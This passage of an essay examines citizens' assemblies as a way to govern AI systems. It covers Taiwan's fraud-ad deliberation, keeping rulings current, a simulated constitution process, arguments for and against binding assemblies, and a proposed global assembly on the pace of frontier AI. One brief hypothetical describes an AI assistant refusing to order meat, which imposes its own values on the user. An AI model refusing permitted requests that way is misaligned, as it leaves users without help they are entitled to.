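A law can bind a company without its consent. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI, and chose 447 people to deliberate at tables of ten. Tang, then the minister, says participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward. A law making platforms liable followed, according to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan 數位治理大使*. Liability gives a platform a strong reason to remove fraudulent advertisements but leaves it free to choose the rest of its ranking formula.

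Some critics conclude that companies should leave this to governments. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies understand their own systems better and can act faster, that some governments are themselves undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. These are good reasons for companies to hold assemblies as well, but they don't justify relying on company assemblies alone, because a voluntary scheme lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

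A public hospital is easier to bind because a health ministry can instruct it. But the law may forbid the hospital from delegating its decisions. Its board would then have to formally adopt the jury's rule, which in practice means level 2.

### Keeping a decision up to date

The Belfer Center thought an assembly on political advertisements could finish in less than three months, while the French climate convention took nine. AI systems change faster than either assembly could work. OpenAI's leading model in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. X used five different values for a single ranking weight between August and December. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. An assembly could easily approve a weight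 for a model that its developer has already replaced.

Much of an assembly's calendar is spent waiting between meetings. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, the members of the French assembly met on seven long weekends, so a panel that already knows the subject could perhaps answer a follow-up question in one weekend.

The form of the decision probably matters more than the speed. Members would do better to bind an operator to results, such as "Delay at most 20 honest claimants for each extra false claim", and let engineers adjust the weights as often as they need to. A rule about results still applies after any number of software updates, whereas "Halve the weight on predicted comments" loses its meaning when the prediction model changes.

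Even a limit of this kind needs revision when people's values or circumstances change. A yearly review is hard for an operator to avoid, but a problem that appears in the feed in February may not be reviewed until November. Automatic triggers could prompt an earlier review by requiring the platform to recall members when reports of abuse rise by 10%, or when the feed's rankings agree with members' earlier judgements less often than an agreed minimum. An outside auditor should track both measures, because a company can reduce reports of abuse by making the report button harder to find.

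Triggers that go off too easily create a backlog. If an event triggers an assembly every two months and each assembly takes four months, an organiser who can run only one at a time will fall three assemblies behind every year. Tang says that Taiwan's ministry now holds a separate assembly for each category of AI risk and invites people whom that kind of AI has harmed.

Members who serve for years understand the system better, but lobbyists also have longer to get to know them. Staggered terms like those in East Belgium are a compromise, since most members always have some experience and nobody stays for long. The staff then remember more of the past decisions than the members do, and can tell each new intake what their predecessors meant. Members can limit this power by writing down their reasons, the options they rejected and the evidence that would have changed their minds. A later panel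 that reads "we chose 20 because the extra fraud would cost £300,000" can check whether the extra fraud would still cost that much.

### A constitution that keeps its disagreements

Beltoft and colleagues want an AI constitution to include this record. Their proposal is for countries that develop their own AI models, with Denmark as the main example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions. A committee, ideally of developers and citizens, would decide which provisions to adopt and whether to mark each as settled, underdetermined or contested, with the minority's wording alongside.

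The contested label is deliberately hard to get. Whoever wants it must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable group, and concerns values instead of facts. "A chatbot may mock religious beliefs" might qualify if believers and non-believers still disagreed after hearing each other out. "Chatbots make pupils worse at arithmetic" would not, because research could settle it. The requirement of an identifiable group may be too strict, since people can disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be without dividing by age, faith or income.

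At each scheduled review, the committee reconsiders the contested provisions. It can mark one as settled if the dispute has faded, or move the minority's wording into the main text. Outsiders can use the record to check for capture. If rural residents lose nine of ten contested provisions over several versions, for example, the committee should explain why. Beltoft and colleagues also want the same people to draft both wordings, because otherwise the minority's version may be less well written.

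A computer simulation of the process runs for 100 rounds. In each round, about 20 of 1,000 simulated citizens propose a provision, and others review existing provisions and may claim that one is contested. A committee of 50 votes on the proposals and claims. Half of its seats go to developers, who are assumed to be honest, and half to citizens drawn by lot. Honest members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time, while members acting in bad faith vote for harmful provisions 95% of the time. A run passes if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution are harmless.

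| Attack by citizens acting in bad faith | Largest share of such citizens at which at least 95% of runs passed |
|---|---|
| Proposing harmful provisions | 55% |
| Flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |
| A mixture of both | 65% |

The process therefore withstood bad faith from half of all citizens when three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. Those members were the 25 developers and about half of the 25 citizens.

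Harmful provisions are kept out mainly by the honest developers. With these voting odds, a harmful provision is more likely than not to pass once 22 of the 50 members act in bad faith. That would take 22 of the 25 citizens if developers hold the other 25 seats, but only 22 of 50 if citizens hold every seat. Beltoft and colleagues also varied the developers' share of seats with at least three-quarters of citizens acting in bad faith. The typical constitution contained almost no harmful provisions when developers held 75% of the seats, and almost only harmful provisions when they held 25% or none.

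This protection does little if the developers work for a company that wants a particular answer. If the roles were reversed, with all 25 citizens honest and all 25 developers wanting a harmful provision, the provision would pass about nine times in ten.

The simulation also produced a backlog when all citizens were honest. The committee can deal with 20 items per round, and new proposals alone use up that capacity, so every claim of disagreement lengthens the queue. At the end, an average of 465 items were still waiting, and 23% of harmless proposals had not made it into the constitution.

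A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, such as how quickly a committee with a fixed capacity falls behind, but not how many Danes would act in bad faith or whether developers are honest. This one also gives every provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, while in a real dispute people disagree about which provisions are harmful. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the probabilities they chose, and they have not yet tried the process with repeated training of a real model.

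### Why should the public decide?

Binding power takes decisions away from owners, managers and individual users, so it needs a justification. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. The order of a hospital queue meets all three conditions. So does the weight a social media feed gives to rumours about crime that could lead to attacks on a minority, while the colour of its "like" button meets none.

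Steingrüber and Baum ask which arguments for democratic alignment succeed. One argument, that large groups make better decisions, often rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the theorem also applies to experts, and 11 experts who are each right 80% of the time would do slightly better, at almost 99%. Assembly members also do not judge independently after weeks of discussion. And the theorem assumes that a right answer exists, while many supporters of democratic alignment start by doubting whether anyone can know one.

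Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. An AI assistant that refuses to order meat imposes somebody else's values on its user. The argument justifies democratic alignment only if four claims hold: an AI system's rules can coerce people, such coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, a democratic procedure can justify it, and experts cannot solve the problem in another way.

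Whether the refusal is coercive depends on the user's alternatives. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, it is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Governments could therefore prevent much of the coercion without an assembly by making sure that people can choose between differently aligned systems. This weakens the argument for an assembly in the case of most chatbots, but not in the case of a public hospital, because Ben cannot switch to another queue to have his pain treated. A feed's users can leave, though they lose something by doing so, but the minority endangered by rumours cannot opt out of the danger.

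The claim about democratic procedures also has problems. The procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some people may reasonably reject, and it cannot justify itself. A result that everyone must find acceptable may also have too little content to govern an AI system. Experts can use decision rules designed for moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory and choosing the action that does best overall. The argument from coercion is therefore strongest where people have no alternative and experts have no agreed answer. Even then, it depends on the people affected having had a say, and nearly all of them have no say in an assembly.

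### Must everyone else defer?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's main objection in her debate with Hennig and colleagues is that if an assembly's decisions are binding, a tiny group does the thinking and everyone else has to "blindly defer" to it. For example, a renter in Leeds may learn that the member most like her in age, income and education voted for a rule she detests. She cannot vote that member out, and she had no influence on what the assembly discussed.

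Lafont also doubts that such decisions would work better. A law on vaccination achieves little unless people get vaccinated, so somebody has to persuade the public anyway. This applies to some AI systems more than others. A new weight changes a feed whether or not users approve, but a triage rule needs doctors to cooperate, and they could get round it by exaggerating their patients' pain.

She is arguing against replacing elected politicians with assemblies. On a platform, executives hold the power, and users cannot vote them out either. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. An assembly with power over a feed would take no power away from voters, although two billion users would still have to accept the judgement of a hundred strangers. The objection is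 stronger for a public hospital, which answers at least indirectly to elected politicians.

Lafont supports assemblies that help the whole public form its opinions and press for change. This avoids blind deference, but the operator still makes the final decision, and governments have mostly acted on advice that suited them. Under Level 2, a possible middle course, the assembly's rule takes effect by default. If the operator vetoes it, everyone else can dispute the operator's published reasons.

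A referendum would give everybody the final say, as in Ireland. It suits a simple and lasting question, such as whether a feed may reward posts for the comments they attract, but not a weight that changes every month. Most voters will not have heard the assembly's evidence, and low turnout helps whoever campaigns hardest. If 1% of two billion users vote, a campaign needs just over ten million votes to win.

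Outsiders defer less blindly to an assembly that publishes its reasons. If it explains why it accepts 20 delayed claimants but not 39, and prints the minority's case next to its own, they can judge the argument. They still need a way to act on that judgement, such as a petition that forces a review. Tang has suggested combining assemblies with online agenda-setting, which would let people who were not chosen influence at least the question. These measures would not give the renter in Leeds a vote on the member who resembles her, but they would give her more influence over the assembly than she now has over the executives who run her feed.

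### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The problem of people who were not chosen is greatest when an assembly claims to speak for humanity. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes such an assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful AI. The assembly would deal with how fast companies build these systems, not directly with what the systems pursue.

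On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that their agreement cannot stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will gain an advantage. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. All of them would prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare.

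The comparison matters because it determines whether reassurance can work. These are invented payoffs for one country.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds, so evidence that raises its confidence from 50% to 80% would change its choice. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does and no reassurance about the rival would change its choice.

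Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, since a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. President Trump seems to see larger gains from winning than they do. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix 2026).

Landemore and Tang argue that if AI competition is a stag hunt, the players need verification and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. A citizens' assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of labs and governments could be a more credible witness.

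An obvious objection is that assemblies are slow, and Landemore has partly conceded it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a global assembly alongside local ones, but in August 2026 Landemore wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there might no longer be time to begin that way, and proposed three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult a large part of humanity and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could amend or replace the draft. The fastest stage depends most on the companies whose power is in question, and Landemore acknowledges that their models are not neutral. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community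 assemblies in September.

An assembly acting as a witness to the pace of AI might need to know about unreleased models or security flaws, but Xiyue warns that sharing technical information with an assembly can be dangerous. If members hear only a summary, they are vouching for something they cannot check. The assembly could instead choose the evaluators and set thresholds in public, and the evaluators could report only whether a lab had crossed a threshold. Governments would still have to trust the evaluators, but the labs would not have chosen them.

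The assembly could not enforce anything either. Landemore expects the global AI constitution produced by her three stages to bind countries only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and governments could cite it, and countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. Governments would have to impose most of these penalties, and the American government controls much of this access. It has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

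Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The respondents did not spend days hearing evidence on the possible downsides of a slowdown, as members of an assembly could. But even level 1 of the Democracy Levels assumes that an authority has asked for advice, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for this assembly's advice.
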